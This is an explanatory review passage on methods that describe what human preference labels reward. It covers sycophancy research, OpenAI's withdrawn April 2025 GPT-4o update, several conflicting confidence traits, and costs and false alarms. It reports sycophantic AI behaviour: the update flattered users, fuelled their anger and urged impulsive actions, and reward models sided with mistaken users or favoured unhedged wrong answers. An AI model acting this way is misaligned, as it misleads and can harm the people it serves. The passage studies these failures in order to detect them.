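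Even a perfect description of the labels might not predict whether a model becomes sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can learn sycophancy from neutral preference data, depending on which teacher model produced the responses. The researchers asked a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, challenged its answers with 11 prompts of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. Some of these reversals may reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than deference. But if the training data contain nothing about agreement, neither auditing nor describing them would reveal the risk, and the developer would have to test the trained model.

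### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

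OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company trusted the positive results from users.

The test with users was a poor safeguard against sycophancy, which consists partly in winning approval that a response doesn't deserve. A test that counts approval will tend to score a sycophantic model higher, and the reward had the same weakness. The expert testers were judging whether the model behaved well, not whether they enjoyed the conversation.

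OpenAI's account is useful because outsiders rarely learn how a company's training signals interact, but it is weak evidence about the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, hedged its explanation with "may have" and "likely", and hasn't published the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up button.

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2023, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company's launch evaluations did not test for it. A description of the ratings based only on the responses would probably have missed agreement with users, though it might have picked up praise. Comparing responses from the old and new models, as VibeCheck does, might have worked best, since the change was clear to OpenAI within two days of the full release.

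### Several traits called confidence

Description methods have found many preferences related to confidence, some favoring confident responses and others disfavoring them. In the table, an ICAI accuracy below 50% means that responses with the trait tend to be rejected.

| Trait | WIMHF, win-rate change | ICAI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is uncertain, noncommittal or evasive | Arena −21, HH-RLHF −14, PRISM −10 | Arena 30%, PRISM 47% |
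| Gives a definitive answer or opinion | PKU-SafeRLHF +9, Reddit +8, PRISM −8 | AlpacaEval 59%, Arena 57%, PRISM 49% |
| Stays neutral | PRISM +9 | PRISM 58%, Arena 41% |
| Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | PRISM −14 | – |
| Avoids acknowledging the complexity of an issue | – | Arena 38%, PRISM 37% |

The two methods mostly agree where they overlap. Both suggest that Arena users dislike noncommittal answers and that PRISM annotators like neutral ones. Their exact figures aren't comparable, because ICAI doesn't control for length and the wordings differ. A few figures are also uncertain. For example, the 30% comes from only about 66 pairs, and the +9 for PKU-SafeRLHF may not be statistically significant.

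On Chatbot Arena, a response that "presents a definitive stance without nuance" tends to win, while one that "avoids acknowledging complexity of the issue" tends to lose. These sound like the same trait, and each applies to about a tenth of the pairs. The judge must have read them differently, perhaps taking the first to mean a clear answer and the second a shallow one. Someone who saw only one of these principles would conclude that Arena users like overconfidence or that they dislike it, depending on which one they saw.

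PRISM shows why a single scale for confidence doesn't work. Annotators tended to reject responses that asserted definitive opinions, but also refusals to give any opinion on controversial topics. They preferred responses that engaged with the question in a balanced way. On a single scale, the two dislikes would partly cancel out, and confidence could appear to have almost no effect on preference.

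WIMHF labels one feature in HH-RLHF "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer". This label combines two traits, since a response can deflect by asking what the user means, or it can give an answer and admit that it might be wrong. The 14-point penalty could come entirely from deflection. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn from these data to avoid any expression of uncertainty, and they connect this to earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. An LLM judge could mark deflection and uncertainty separately in the pairs where the feature is active, to show which one annotators disliked.

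The published figures also don't support the claim by Findeis and colleagues that the preference for assertiveness is notably common in political contexts. On Chatbot Arena, three principles favoring divisive or one-sided political responses matched the recorded preference only 49% to 52% of the time, on roughly 90 to 140 pairs each. In PRISM they matched it 39% to 44% of the time, so those responses clearly tended to lose.

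Their other suggestion, that annotators may favour assertive answers because chatbots hedge too much, is more convincing. Suppose people like responses best at 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 10, but every response in a dataset falls between 1 and 4. The more confident response would always win, and both ICAI and WIMHF would correctly report a preference for confidence. A model trained on these pairs could still go well past 5, because none of them includes a response that was rejected for being too confident.

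These results don't show whether annotators reward *unjustified* confidence. A definitive answer is a fault only when the evidence doesn't support it, and neither ICAI nor WIMHF checks the facts. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, where checking would be easiest. The best evidence comes from the other two routes, which showed that assertive wording hid errors from people and that reward models preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging.

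### Costs, surprises and false alarms

Description methods are cheap to run. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one AlpacaEval run of their main experiment cost $2.20 and repeating most of the paper's experiments would cost about $52. A full UNMASK run on a classification dataset cost $9.54, with $2.42 spent on finding the patterns and most of the rest on testing them on rewritten texts. In WIMHF, testing five names for each of 32 features on 300 pairs takes 48,000 short judgements, whatever the dataset's size. The sycophancy audit by Sharma and colleagues took about 360,000 judgements for two dozen traits. These amounts are small for a company that trains language models. The larger demand is on the time of the people who read the pairs and decide what a result means.

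Description methods are also the best way to find unexpected patterns in the data, such as the result on sustainability. Searches that probe reward models find odd traits too, but some of those, like triple spaces, probably don't come from the labels.

Finding many traits also produces many false alarms. In RewardBench 2, UNMASK found that responses naming Harry Potter houses were more likely to be chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava call this noise specific to one topic. A simpler explanation is that some prompt asked for the name of a house, and the chosen responses gave the correct one. WIMHF's label about sustainability is similar, since annotators probably rejected those responses mainly because they were irrelevant. Both associations are real, but it would be a mistake to read them as general preferences.

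UNMASK's results on ordinary text classifiers suggest how common such mistakes could be. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote examples to remove a pattern and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns had passed the statistical tests. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both classifiers were trained on the same data. For film reviews, they could test 13 patterns, and BERT depended on none. These patterns were words like "worst" and "excellent", which predict the rating because reviewers use them to express their opinion.

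The rewriting test can also miss real effects. The pattern with the highest odds ratio in the sentence dataset failed for both classifiers, probably because the test had only 27 examples. Removing the pattern still lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava instead take the failure as a sign that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

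They didn't run this test on RewardBench 2, so the patterns found there remain associations, like the results of ICAI and WIMHF. Adding such a test to a description method would show which of the listed traits a given reward model uses. Developers would have to repeat the test for each reward model, and like other ways of probing reward models, it wouldn't show what influenced the annotators' choices.

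The table below sets the three routes side by side. All of them need human judgement, but at different stages.

| | Automatic descriptions | Audits and experiments with people | Reward model probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | ICAI: the longer response wins about 57% of the time on Arena and PRISM. WIMHF holds length constant | The longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in three other datasets | Older models favour longer versions; several newer ones penalise padding |
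| Flattery | No preference for agreement reported | The more validating response wins 59% of the time on HH-RLHF and Arena, 52% on Community Alignment | Five models side with a mistaken user 24% to 63% of the time |
| Confidence | Several traits with opposite signs | People prefer assertive wording and miss more errors in it | All five models prefer a wrong answer without hedging |
| Cost | A few dollars per run, or tens of thousands of short judgements | Days of reading, or hundreds of thousands of judgements | About $60 for 25,000 double rewrites |
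| Unexpected finds | Many | Few, mostly by human readers | Some, if a program proposes the traits |
| False alarms | Frequent: loose labels, traits that occur together | Traits that occur together | Side effects of rewriting |
| Causal strength | Association only | Association in audits; causal in wording experiments | Causal for the reward model, not for annotators |
| Human judgement | Afterwards, to interpret the list | Beforehand, to choose and define traits | To check the rewrites and decide what counts as a fault |
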